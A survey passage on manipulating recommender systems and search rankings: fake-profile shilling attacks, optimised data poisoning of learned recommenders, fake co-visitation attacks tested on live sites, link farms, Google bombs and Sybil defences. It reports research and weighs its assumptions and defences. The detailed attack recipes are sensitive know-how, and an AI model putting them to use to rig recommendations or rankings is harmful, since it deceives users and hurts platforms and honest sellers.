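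Their data held 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. They chose 22 target films, which had between zero and 2,654 ratings, and attacked them all at once with 25, 50 or 100 fake users, called bots. RandomBots followed the random model, with ratings scattered around the data's average of 3.6, and AverageBots followed the average model. The 24 experiments tested each bot type at all three attack sizes, in both push and nuke attacks, against both algorithms.

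The table shows the results of the push attacks. The first three columns of figures give the prediction shift in points, and the last two give the number of target films in a user's top 40, calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Algorithm and bot | 25 bots | 50 bots | 100 bots | Top 40 before | Top 40 with 100 bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, Random | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
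| User-based, Average | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Item-based, Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Item-based, Average | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Under the user-based method, 25 AverageBots, or one for every 300 genuine users, raised predicted ratings by a full point. With 100 bots, the 22 target films took up more than a quarter of the average user's 40-film list, whereas a random list of that length would contain 0.26 of them on average.

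RandomBots' ratings have nothing to do with anyone's taste, but correlations between unrelated records vary around zero, so some bots match a user by chance. The average user in the data had rated 134 films, and about 12 out of 100 RandomBots would exceed the 0.1 threshold for such a user. Once a bot becomes a neighbour, its rating of 5 for the target counts as 1.4 above its average of 3.6. If bots fill the whole neighbourhood, a user who also averages 3.6 gets a prediction of 5.

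The formula also explains why obscure films gained most. Only people who have rated a film can be neighbours for it, so a film with seven genuine ratings has at most seven genuine neighbours, and bots easily fill the remaining places. A pre-publication reviewer suggested that 20 neighbours were too few and that a larger group would dilute the bots. When Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours, the attack became slightly easier. This fits the formula, because 18 of the 22 target films had fewer than 500 ratings and so had too few genuine raters to dilute the bots.

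When Lam and Riedl counted the target films in each user's top 40, they weighted films tied for the last places by their chance of making the list. Suppose a user's top five has one target film in second place, and three films, one of them another target, tied for the last two places. The second target has a two-thirds chance of appearing, so the count is 1.67. Without this rule, the count would depend on how the software broke ties, which matters when an attack gives many films the same maximum prediction. After 100 AverageBots, 48 percent of the user-based predictions for target films were at the maximum of 5.

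The item-based method almost never predicted a 5, as expected from a method that averages the user's own ratings. AverageBots raised its predictions far more than RandomBots did but put fewer target films on users' lists. Using 100 AverageBots put fewer target films there than using 25.

For nuking, 100 AverageBots cut the number of target films in users' lists by 75 percent under the user-based method and 71 percent under the item-based one. The starting counts were only 0.57 and 0.24, so there was little to remove. RandomBots used to nuke films under the item-based method instead increased the films' presence in the lists by as much as 333 percent. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this, though in small test cases they had seen attacks move an item in opposite directions for different users.

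### Why overall accuracy hardly changed

Lam and Riedl measured how attacks changed the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on data held back for testing. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 points, so an operator might not notice an attack by monitoring prediction error.

The attack raises the average error only slightly, mainly because it targets only a few films. The 22 targets had 10,010 ratings, about 1 percent of the data. If every prediction for them became a full point worse, the average error over all films would rise by only 0.01. The rest of the observed increase probably came from bots displacing genuine neighbours when the system predicted ratings for other films. Users would not notice such a small change because MovieLens rounded its predictions to the nearest half star.

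Lam and Riedl found that some of the increases in error were as large as the improvements that researchers call significant when they compare algorithms, so an operator who tracked the error closely might notice a crude attack. But the error figure doesn't identify which film is under attack, and an attacker with one target would raise the error much less.

### The cost of rating every film

Each of Lam and Riedl's bots rated all 3,404 films, about 25 times as many as the average user. The n/50 correction made this necessary, or at least convenient, because earlier fakes with few ratings had too little in common with real users to have much influence once it was applied. Together, 100 bots added 340,400 ratings, about a third as many as all the genuine users. Since such long records are easy to spot, Lam and Riedl's figures are best read as the effect of 100 fake accounts on a system that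 doesn't check for them.

Williams's thesis tested shorter profiles on a smaller MovieLens set, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. With fakes equal to 5 percent of the genuine users, about 47 accounts, the average model raised predictions by 1.7 points. Each fake rated only 3 percent of the films, or about 50, while the average genuine user had rated 106. Fakes built with the random model had to rate 6 percent of the films to raise predictions by just over 1.4 points. The bandwagon model did nearly as well as the average model when each fake rated 3 percent of the films plus five blockbusters.

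These results suggest that an attacker can avoid very long fake profiles, but they depend on the algorithm. The DePaul University researchers, including Burke, Mobasher and Williams, ignored similarities below 0.1, as Lam and Riedl did, but their published description of the method doesn't include a reduction for similarities based on few shared films. A fake profile with 50 random films would share about three with the average user in the DePaul data. Under Lam and Riedl's correction, its similarity to that user could be at most 0.06, so the system would ignore it. Adding five blockbusters could raise the overlap to eight films and the maximum similarity to 0.16, which would be enough to pass the 0.1 threshold for some users. The correction therefore forces attackers to use either long profiles, which are conspicuous, or popular items, which all the fakes would then share.

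### The segment attack on the item-based method

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method, partly because it resisted their bots better. Mobasher and colleagues confirmed that the average and bandwagon models have little effect on it. Neither model put the target film on more than about 3 percent of users' lists, even with 50 places per list.

The DePaul group then designed the segment model specifically for this algorithm. It makes the target look similar to items that a chosen audience already likes, and its signal is far stronger than the average model's. For example, a fake profile might give 5 to the target and to three horror films, and 1 to 50 fillers. Its average rating is then 1.3, so its ratings of the target and of each horror film are 3.7 above average. This adds 13.7 (3.7 × 3.7) to the numerator of the similarity between the target and each horror film.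 A fake profile from the average model might give the target 5 and a horror film 3.9, with an average of 3.6, which adds about 0.4.

Suppose 16 genuine users have rated both the target and one of the horror films, each a point above or below their own average, with no overall pattern, so the similarity between the two films is zero. Ten segment-attack profiles would raise it to 0.90. Ten average-model profiles would raise it only to about 0.15, even if they all happened to rate that horror film. After the segment attack, a fan who gave the horror films 5, 4 and 5 would see a high prediction for the target, because the system would average those three ratings.

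Williams and colleagues tested this on the smaller MovieLens data. They used five horror films, *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*, and counted as fans the users who had given at least three of them a 4 or a 5. They attacked 50 target films, one at a time. With about ten fake profiles, equal to 1 percent of the number of genuine users, the item-based prediction for fans rose by about 0.6 points, and the user-based prediction rose more. The effect across all users was unremarkable, which helps to hide the attack.

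The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers measured the effect on people who had highly rated the same films that the fake profiles contained. A real seller would have to guess the right films. Mobasher and colleagues tested how much this matters by including people who had liked only two of the five films, or only one. The effect declined but was still strong for those who had liked two. They found similar results for an audience defined by Harrison Ford films.

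Williams and colleagues found that a third kind of algorithm was more resistant to attack. It uses a statistical model to sort users into overlapping groups and predicts from the groups' combined ratings. The segment attack shifted its predictions less when there were few fakes. Once fakes exceeded about 5 percent of users, the shift levelled off, whereas it kept growing under the item-based method. The researchers attributed this to the fact that no individual fake profile feeds directly into a prediction.

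### What still applies to current recommenders

Collaborative filtering is still vulnerable to fake profiles. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted fake users into data for five popular recommendation models and promoted their chosen items on three real datasets. On sites that still use the older algorithms, user-based filtering also seems to remain more vulnerable than item-based filtering. *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a summary by the podcast Data Skeptic, reports that as few as 500 fake profiles can affect user-based recommendations, while attacking the item-based method takes considerably more resources.

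The exact figures from 2004 to 2006 do not apply to other systems, because they depend on the formulas and settings used. The random and average models also do not apply directly to a service that records only clicks or plays, since it has no average ratings to imitate. The reasoning behind the bandwagon and segment models applies more readily, because it needs only records in which the target appears beside popular items or a certain audience's favourites. The music fans who placed an artist's song at chosen points in their playlists used a similar idea with genuine accounts.

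Vo and Nguyen (2026) note in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that fixed recipes are easier to detect. Bandwagon or segment profiles built from one recipe all share the same group of highly rated items, which a classifier can look for. In Vo and Nguyen's attack, a central coordinator instead directs a group of software agents that switch roles and adapt to the recommender under attack. In their tests, it promoted items more strongly than earlier attacks with the same budget and made the detectors they tried less effective. Other attackers use no recipe and compute the fake ratings by optimisation.

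## Fake data optimised against a learned recommender

In the 2010s researchers began to generate fake profiles by optimisation instead of building them by hand from fixed rules. They searched for the fake data that would most help the target item, given how the recommender learns. These attacks beat the hand-made ones in most tests, but they need more information, such as other users' records and a good guess at the learning method. Researchers still disagree about how much of this information a real attacker could obtain.

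### How matrix factorisation learns from ratings

Ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and almost every cell is blank. Matrix factorisation fills the blanks by giving each user u and each item i a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, written p(u)·q(i). If one entry happened to stand for horror, a user with a high number there would get high predictions for films with a high number there. Nobody labels the entries in advance. Training finds whatever numbers make this total smallest:

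Σ [r(u,i) − p(u)·q(i)]² + λ · (Σ |p(u)|² + Σ |q(i)|²)

The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit the known ratings. The second part penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting noise in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common training method holds the item vectors fixed while it finds the best user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats until little changes.

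Many sites have only clicks or purchases to learn from. Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF) records a 1 where a user acted on an item and a 0 elsewhere. It gives the 1s more weight because a 0 may only mean that the user never saw the item.

A fake profile changes other people's predictions by changing the item vectors. Suppose each vector has a single entry, λ is 1, and ratings count as points above or below the average. If the users' numbers stay fixed, the best number for a film is

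q = Σ p(u) · r(u) / (1 + Σ p(u)²)

Nine genuine fans, each with p = 1, have given the film an average rating, so q is 0. Three fake users, whose other ratings led the model to give them p = 1 too, rate the film two points above average. This raises q to 6/13 and the prediction for every fan by 0.46 points. With 99 genuine raters instead of nine, the prediction would rise by 0.06 points. As in the older attacks, the fake users' other ratings determine whom they influence, and predictions for items with many honest ratings are hard to shift.

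### A search with a training run inside it

An attacker who wants the best possible fake data faces two nested problems. The inner one is the site's: train a model on genuine and fake data together. The outer one is the attacker's: choose the fake data so that the model which comes out of that training recommends the target as widely as possible. With X for the genuine data, F for the fake data and θ for everything the model learns, the problem is:

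choose F to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises T(X, θ) + T(F, θ)

T is the training error, and A is low when genuine users see the target near the top of their lists. The attacker can create only a limited number of fake users, and each can rate only a limited number of items.

The hit ratio, the natural choice for A, changes in jumps. An item that climbs from 400th place to 30th still misses a top-20 list, so the attacker cannot see from the hit ratio that the fake data is improving. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) uses a smoother measure. It compares the target's predicted score with the scores of all other items for each genuine user, and it improves whenever the target's score rises relative to the others for any user.

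Researchers cannot test every possible set of fake data, because each test means training a model and there are too many sets. With five fake users and 20,679 items, each of which a user either has or has not bought, there are 2 to the power 103,395. Researchers therefore start from arbitrary fake profiles, train a model, and calculate for each entry in the profiles whether a slight increase would help the target. They adjust the entries accordingly, round them to values that the site accepts, and train again.

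The difficult step is calculating that effect, known as the gradient. By the chain rule it has two parts:

dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂F)

In matrix factorisation the first part is zero, because a genuine user's predictions come only from the trained vectors. That leaves the second part, which measures how the result of a whole training run would have changed if one fake entry had been slightly different.

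### From full knowledge to stand-in models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, answered that question with a shortcut. Once training has finished, each vector satisfies an equation like the one for q above, so they differentiated the equation instead of the training run. In the one-number example, each extra point from a fake user raises the film's number by 1/13. The shortcut ignores how the genuine users' vectors would also adjust to the changed items. They chose the items each fake user rated at random and optimised only the ratings.

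Their attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. They defended this extreme assumption as a way to measure the worst case, following the old rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The attacker could aim to make predictions less accurate in general, raise or lower the predicted ratings of chosen items, or raise one item while changing all other predictions as little as possible, so that the attack is less noticeable. For attackers worried about detection, they added a version that keeps the fake users' ratings close to those of normal users.

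*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes an attack that uses influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one record were given slightly more weight, without refitting it. The attack uses this estimate to find the genuine users who matter most for a target item, and it outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's experiments.

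Tang and colleagues made two criticisms of the work up to 2020. The first was that earlier studies had left out the second part of the gradient, which made their attacks weaker than they could have been. This is unfair to Li and colleagues, who had approximated that part. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of time and memory, so Tang and colleagues proposed two approximations that need less of both. Their second criticism, which matters more for judging the threat, was that the earlier experiments attacked a model identical to the one on which the attacker had practised.

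A real attacker usually has to develop fake profiles on a surrogate, or stand-in model. The profiles must then transfer, meaning that they also work on the real system, which may learn differently. Transfer is plausible because different models learn from the same records. If many accounts buy two books together, for example, most methods will treat the books as related. Tang and colleagues tested transfer between different models on records of people's visits to venues.

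Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the approach to neural networks. Their main target combined matrix factorisation with a multilayer network, which can learn more complicated relations between users and items. Such a model takes so long to train that retraining it many times is impractical for an attacker. Huang and colleagues instead built one "poison model" to imitate a recommender that an attack had already corrupted, and used its predictions of what each fake user would rate to help pick that user's items.

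On data from the music site Last.fm, with fake users equal to 5 percent of the genuine ones, the attack put unpopular target items on about 52.6 times as many users' lists. The starting number was probably close to zero, since hardly any list includes an unpopular item before an attack. On MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings by 6,040 people, about 300 fake accounts put a randomly chosen target on the lists of about 60 people. That hit ratio of 0.0099 was about 1.2 times that of the best rival attack.

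Limited knowledge weakened the attack only a little. When the attacker knew only 30 percent of the ratings, the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M was still 0.0092. When the attacker didn't know the network's structure, randomly chosen target items still reached about 5.5 times more users on a smaller film dataset. Huang and colleagues also trained a detector on the statistics of users' ratings. It worked well against earlier attacks but classified about 30 percent of the fake users from their own attack as genuine.

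### Fake joint visits on live sites

The attacks above all need accounts with histories. Attacking a feature such as "People who viewed this also viewed" may require much less, because such features often rely on co-visitation. This is a count of how often people visit two items together, for example by watching one video after another in the same browser session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested how far fake joint visits could manipulate such lists on real websites.

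These systems score the similarity of items i and j as

s(i,j) = w(i,j) / f(w(i), w(j))

where w(i,j) is the number of joint visits and w(i) and w(j) are the total visits to each item. Dividing by popularity keeps blockbusters from appearing on every list. According to the companies' own publications, YouTube's f multiplied the two totals and Amazon's took the square root of that product.

The division also makes less popular items easy to attach to others. Suppose the last video on a list has 10,000 views, 400 of them joint with the video being watched, and the target has 1,000 views, none of them joint. YouTube's rule ranks candidates by the share of their views that are joint, because the visits to the video being watched cancel out. The target needs a share above 4 percent, which takes 42 fake joint visits, compared with 135 under the square-root rule. YouTube also excluded videos with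 very few views, so a new video would first have to pass that minimum.

A formula gives the effect of each fake visit, so the attacker has no inner training problem to solve. Yang and colleagues call the items whose lists the attacker wants to enter anchor items. The attacker compares the number of fake joint visits each anchor requires with its share of the site's traffic, then picks the anchors that give the most exposure for a limited number of fake visits. To demote an item, the attacker promotes the ones listed just below it until it drops off the list.

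An attacker who knows every count can calculate exactly how many fake visits are needed to make the target appear. One who sees only the public lists has to estimate the counts, add visits and watch whether the target appears. In a simulation with 100,000 items, attackers who saw only the public lists still got almost a third of the exposure that fully informed attackers did.

Yang and colleagues then ran the attack from a single computer on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, spent about a week estimating hidden quantities, and attacked for three weeks. Their estimates were better on YouTube because it shows view counts. More than half of the attacks on YouTube anchors succeeded, and each promoted video reached the lists of more than 200 other videos on average. On eBay, which hid its view counts, they could attack fewer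 anchors and succeeded with a smaller share of them. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others, although some listed restaurants seemed impossible to displace, perhaps because they had paid for their places. On LinkedIn, a promoted profile was added to about 15 lists. On Amazon the attack worked only on products with few recent sales, because better-selling products showed lists based on purchases, which would have cost too much to fake.

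These are the strongest results in this line of work because the systems were real and the attackers knew little about them. However, they measure places on lists, not views or sales. The 200 videos that carried a promoted video had more than 600,000 views between them, but most of those views probably came before the attack, so they indicate possible exposure, not an audience the attack reached. The researchers also avoided very popular anchors, choosing ones with 500 to 10,000 views.

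Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no way to get such results without affecting real recommendations. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, followed the sites' rules for disclosing security flaws, and confirmed that their study was exempt from ethics board review. To test the personal recommendations on YouTube's home page, they registered 25 accounts of their own and attacked only those. These precautions protected the companies and most visitors fairly well, but did less for the people whose restaurants, products or profiles the demotion tests were meant to push off lists.

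The experiments also suggested that giving attackers less information is a simple defence, because they then waste more fake visits. In the simulation, showing each item's popularity only as a range, in steps of 2,000 views, cut the attack's effect by about 40 percent.

### Attacks with fewer accounts

Attacks on learned recommenders have typically needed fake users equal to at least 1 percent of the genuine ones, according to *IndirectAD*. On a site with a million users, that would be 10,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* aims to work with only 500, or 0.05 percent, by promoting the target through a second item.

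Suppose a seller wants to show a cookbook to readers of thrillers. Few of them are interested in cookbooks, so the model places the cookbook far from them, and moving it closer takes many fake profiles. A particular thriller would be much easier to promote to the same readers, so the attacker puts both books in the fake profiles and optimises the profiles to raise both. As the thriller rises, the cookbook rises with it, because the model has learned that the same people buy both. *IndirectAD* calls the thriller the trigger item. The attacker chooses it by testing on a surrogate model which item one round of optimisation helps most. In the main test, choosing an item because the intended audience already ranked it higher than other users did was less than half as effective.

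The experiments used Amazon ratings of books and crafts, data on Steam games, and MovieLens-1M. The surrogate was a WRMF model trained on half of the users, and the victims were WRMF and two kinds of neural network. For the books, the attack aimed at one of ten groups of readers with similar histories. Against WRMF, five fake users put the target on the top-20 lists of 0.38 percent of that group, and ten put it on the lists of 1.14 percent. The target appeared on none of these lists without an attack, or under Tang and colleagues' attack with either five or ten fake users.

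Those two results amount to only about 25 and eight readers, because the dataset has 21,965 readers and an average group has about 2,200. When the audience was a random third of all readers instead of a group with shared tastes, ten fake users reached 0.4 percent of it, or about 29 people, and five reached fewer than one person on average. The method needs shared tastes because otherwise no single trigger appeals to most of the audience.

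The MovieLens results are less informative. At the 0.05 percent level, the attacker had a single fake user. With one of the neural networks, the target's hit ratio before any attack was 6.4 percent in one set of runs and 7.0 percent in another. The attack added only 0.2 to 0.3 points in each, less than the gap between those two baselines, so the gain could be chance.

Putting the same two items in every fake profile also creates a pattern that can be detected. A simple detector that scores profiles by how often their items occur together ranked a fake user as more suspicious than a genuine one 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Tang and colleagues' fakes and 50 percent for guessing. An older detector, Catch the Black Sheep, scored at most 22 percent, which means it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real people. *IndirectAD* counts this as a failure to flag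 the fakes, but reversing the detector's ranking would have placed the fake user above the genuine one at least 78 percent of the time.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Xie and colleagues tested how well Tang and colleagues' attack works when the real system differs from the surrogate. They used MovieLens-1M, with WRMF as the surrogate and top-10 lists. The attack raised the hit ratio by 32 percent when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 16 to 22 percent for three other models. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to overfitting, meaning that the optimisation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the other models don't share.

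The proposed remedy, sharpness-aware poisoning, adds a third level to the problem. After training the surrogate, the attacker shifts its learned parameters slightly in whatever direction hurts the attack most, then improves the fake data against this shifted model. This favours fake profiles that work over a range of parameter values rather than at one exact setting. The extra step adds little computing time.

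Xie and colleagues support this with a proof that the method limits how badly the attack can do on the real model, provided that model's parameters are close to the surrogate's. That condition is doubtful, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. In matrix factorisation, two models can make identical predictions with very different parameters, because rotating all the user and item vectors together changes the parameters but not the predictions.

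The table gives the share of MovieLens-1M users whose top 20 recommendations contained at least one of five target films, when the number of fake users was 1 percent of the number of genuine ones. BPR is matrix factorisation trained on pairs of items to rank the one a user chose above the one they didn't. The last three models pass information along a network that links users to their items.

| Real system | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the sharpness step |
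|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The step helped most on BPR and LightGCN, where it raised the hit ratio by about 30 percent over the plain attack. The improvement on WRMF was no larger than the variation between runs. This pattern fits the overfitting explanation, as does a test with LightGCN as the surrogate. In that test, the plain attack did better against LightGCN than before and worse against WRMF and BPR.

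The gains shrink on larger catalogues. In Amazon book data covering 52,643 users and 91,599 books, the full attack raised the hit ratio under LightGCN from 0.158 to 0.188 percent, so about 526 fake accounts gained the five target books about 16 additional readers. On MovieLens-1M, which has 3,232 films, 60 fake accounts gained about 135 additional viewers.

Unpopular targets were also harder to promote. Under LightGCN, the full attack raised the hit ratio for popular films from 8.1 to 13.3 percent, and for unpopular ones from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. Lam and Riedl found the opposite under user-based filtering, where obscure films gained most. Fake ratings move an obscure film's vector more easily, as the one-number example showed, but the film starts much further from the top of users' lists.

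All these methods need records to train a surrogate on. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a language model to simulate fake users for attackers who have few such records. Language models contain much information about what film fans or parents of small children tend to buy, so the profiles may look natural without access to the site's records. They may be less influential than optimised profiles, though, because a simulated shopper may not choose the items that move the target most.

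### How closely the tests resemble a real attack

Except in the co-visitation study, researchers tested these attacks offline by adding fake rows to a public dataset, training a model on it and measuring how its recommendations changed. They did not have to register accounts, keep them active for months or evade a fraud team. *IndirectAD* states that its results are not evidence about large commercial platforms, and lists bot detection and checks on the timing of users' actions among the obstacles it left out.

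Account verification is probably not the main obstacle for attackers. At the average price for Amazon, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost only about $1,200, while faking purchases for them would cost far more.

Results expressed as a share of fake users are also hard to extrapolate from a small dataset to a large site. How far fake ratings move an item's vector depends mostly on how many people have rated that item, not on how many users the site has. A book with nine ratings is about as easy to shift on a site with 50 million users as on one with 50,000. But large sites also have many more items competing for the same 20 places, as the Amazon results suggest. The required share could therefore be much lower or much higher than in the tests, and offline results on a few thousand users can't show which.

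Access to data is the most disputed assumption. Tang and colleagues consider it reasonable because Amazon's reviews, Twitter's follower lists and Quora's upvotes were public. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues studied what an attacker could collect by crawling, or using software to visit a site's pages one after another. Because sites limit crawling with CAPTCHAs and address blocking, the simulated crawler stopped after 0.5 percent of the user and item pages. The attacker then used the collected ratings to create hand-made profiles, such as bandwagon profiles and copies of real users, and added a number equal to 5 percent of the users.

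Every attack based on crawled data failed on the larger of Aiolli and colleagues' seven datasets. On FilmTrust, with 1,507 users, the attacks succeeded unless the crawler had chosen its pages at random. No attack worked on BookCrossing, the dataset they thought closest to real conditions, which has far more books than readers. Fake profiles usually raised the target's predicted rating by about a point, but in most cases this was not enough to bring it into the top ten. Aiolli and colleagues concluded that crawling gives useful knowledge about a competitor's system, but not enough for a successful attack in practice.

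That conclusion applies to the attacks they tested, which were the older recipes used against a nearest-neighbour recommender. They did not try fake data optimised against a surrogate. Optimised attacks have done well with partial data, but the attackers in those tests still had a lot of it. Huang and colleagues' attacker had 30 percent of all ratings, and the one in *IndirectAD* had the complete records of half the users. None of these studies tested whether optimisation could make up for a crawl that collects little data.

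Offline tests also leave out the feedback attackers get on a live site, where they can see whether the target has appeared on a list and adjust. Yang and colleagues relied on this feedback where the sites hid their counts. Their attack succeeded with less information than Aiolli and colleagues' attacker had, partly because joint visits need neither a rating history nor, on some sites, an account. The recommenders Yang and colleagues tested may have changed a lot since 2017.

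A site's operator could answer much of this by adding fake profiles to a private copy of its data, training its own model with and without them, and running its usual fraud checks on those profiles. This would not expose anyone to manipulated results. Outside researchers cannot do this because they have neither the full data nor the model.

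## Links built to raise a page's rank

Search engines count links between web pages as well as what visitors do. Links can be easier to fake than ratings because a spammer needs no accounts or purchase histories, only web pages to fill with links to the page they want to promote. How much those links raise the page's rank depends on the formula that turns links into a score.

### The random surfer

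PageRank, the formula that Google's founders published in 1998, gives each page the long-run share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on it. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A typical value of c is 0.85, which makes the surfer jump about every seven steps. On a web of N pages, the score of page i is

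p(i) = (1 − c)/N + c · Σ p(j)/o(j)

The sum runs over the pages j that link to i, and o(j) is the number of links on page j. The first term is the page's share of the random jumps, which it gets whether or not any page links to it. The second is the score it receives through links, and a link adds more if it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. If every page contains at least one link, the scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/N.

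Google also looked at keywords and many other factors, so a high PageRank improved a page's position in the results without guaranteeing it.

### What a link farm earns

A link farm is a group of pages that one party controls and uses to raise the score of a target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to arrange one. In their layout, k extra pages link only to the target, and the target links back to each of them. Let t be the target's score, b the score of each extra page, and L the score that flows in from outside, for example through a link the spammer left on an unmoderated bulletin board. Each extra page gets its share of the jumps and an equal part of what the target passes on:

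b = (1 − c)/N + ct/k

The target gets L, its own share of the jumps, and everything the extra pages pass on:

t = L + (1 − c)/N + ckb

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = L + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²t, and solving for t gives

t = L/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c at 0.85, the farm multiplies the score its target gets from outside links by about 3.6, and each extra page adds about 0.46/N, nearly half the score of an average page. A farm of 100 pages therefore gives its target about 46 times the average score even if no outside page links to it.

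The multiplier comes from the links back, because a surfer who reaches the target keeps returning to it until the next jump. One extra page is enough for this. The target also gains from the extra pages' combined share of the jumps, which grows with every page added. If pages cost nothing, a spammer can push the target's score towards 46 percent of the web's total. The score cannot go higher in this layout because the surfer keeps leaving the target for the extra pages.

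Each farm page adds the same amount to the target's PageRank whether the target has ten honest links or ten thousand, whereas honest ratings dilute the effect of fake ones on an average. Only the size of the web reduces the gain. On a web of 10 billion pages, a spammer would need about 22,000 extra pages to make the surfer spend a millionth of the time on the target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that the cost of domain names, hosting and labour would limit a farm's size. PageRank's resistance to farms therefore depends on the price of pages, much as a review site's resistance to fake reviews depends on the price of accounts.

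The search engine also has to find the extra pages before they count. In this layout, a crawler that reaches the target through a single outside link can follow the target's links to all the extra pages.

### Alliances and link bombs

Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If the targets of two farms link to each other and drop the links to their own extra pages, both targets' scores rise. Two targets with 100 extra pages each would go from about 46 times the average score to 86 times. The total score of all the pages stays the same, but the targets no longer pass any of theirs to the extra pages, where it does nothing for the spammers. If a farm with 100 extra pages joins one with 1,000, the smaller farm's target rises from 46 to about 437 times the average, and the larger farm's target rises from 460 to about 500.

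Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that their single-farm layout gives the highest possible score if the inflow from outside the farm is fixed. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011) considered this assumption a significant limitation in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, and studied attackers who want to promote a page they do not control. Such attacks are called "Google bombs". In the early 2000s, campaigners used them to make the American president's online biography the top result for "miserable failure", and some campaigns succeeded with as few as 25 links.

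Adalı and colleagues proved that each attacker should link to the target and to nothing else. This maximises both the target's score and its place in the ranking. The ranking result is harder to prove because an attack could also lift some other page above the target. In a small network of only the target and ten attackers, with c at 0.85, direct links multiply the target's score by 9.5. The factor falls to 8.4 if the attackers also link to each other in a ring, and to 4.6 if every attacker also links to every other.

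The most effective link attack is hard to detect because it looks like a set of unrelated pages that happen to share a link. Attackers who don't want to link to the target directly can all link to one page that links to it, although the target then receives less of the score.

### Restarting only at vetted pages

In TrustRank, a method from 2004, the surfer jumps only to pages that people have vetted, so other pages no longer gain score merely by existing. The pages of a farm get no share of the jumps, which removes the second part of the target's score and leaves only L/(1 − c²). The spammer can still multiply the outside score by adding one page, but adding a thousand has no greater effect. SybilRank uses a similar idea to find fake accounts on social networks.

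This protection lowers the scores of honest pages far from the vetted ones. If a page is d links away from the nearest vetted page, the surfer reaches it before the next jump with a probability of at most c to the power d. This limit is 44 percent for five links and 20 percent for ten, and the actual probability is lower if the pages on the way have other links. A page that can't be reached by following links from any vetted page scores zero, however many honest people link to it.

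*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the bias with a ring in which each page links only to the next. If the ring has 100 pages and one is vetted, a surfer who never jumps spends 1 percent of the time on each page. With jumps to the vetted page, that page gets 15 percent, while the page halfway round gets about 0.004 percent, roughly 1/225 of its share without jumps.

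Real networks are usually less extreme than the ring. On many of them, the position of a random walk soon depends very little on where it started, a property called fast mixing. Farach-Colton and colleagues proved that if jumps are also rare enough, no important page gets much less score than it should, and the error is mainly extra score concentrated around the vetted page. But a group of honest sites with few links from the rest of the web could still get too little score, like the pages on the far side of the ring.

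### Why rules that treat all nodes alike fail

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked which rules for computing reputation from a graph can withstand fake nodes, whether the nodes stand for pages, people or computers. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) summarises the two definitions of Sybil-proofness they used. A rule is value Sybil-proof if none of an attacker's identities can get a higher score than the attacker had without fakes. It is rank Sybil-proof if none of those identities can overtake a node that ranked above the attacker without fakes.

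Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric rule can meet this standard. A rule is symmetric if a node's score depends only on the pattern of links and not on which node it is, as in PageRank with random jumps to all pages. In the proof, an attacker copies the network. Suppose an attacker with a poor reputation in a network of 1,000 nodes creates 1,000 fakes and links them in the same pattern. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake in the top node's position must get the same score as the real top node. Adding one more fake that links to it would put it ahead under any rule that rewards links.

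Farach-Colton and colleagues used the same construction to show that any ranking that doesn't use vetted pages can give a spammer half the total score for free.

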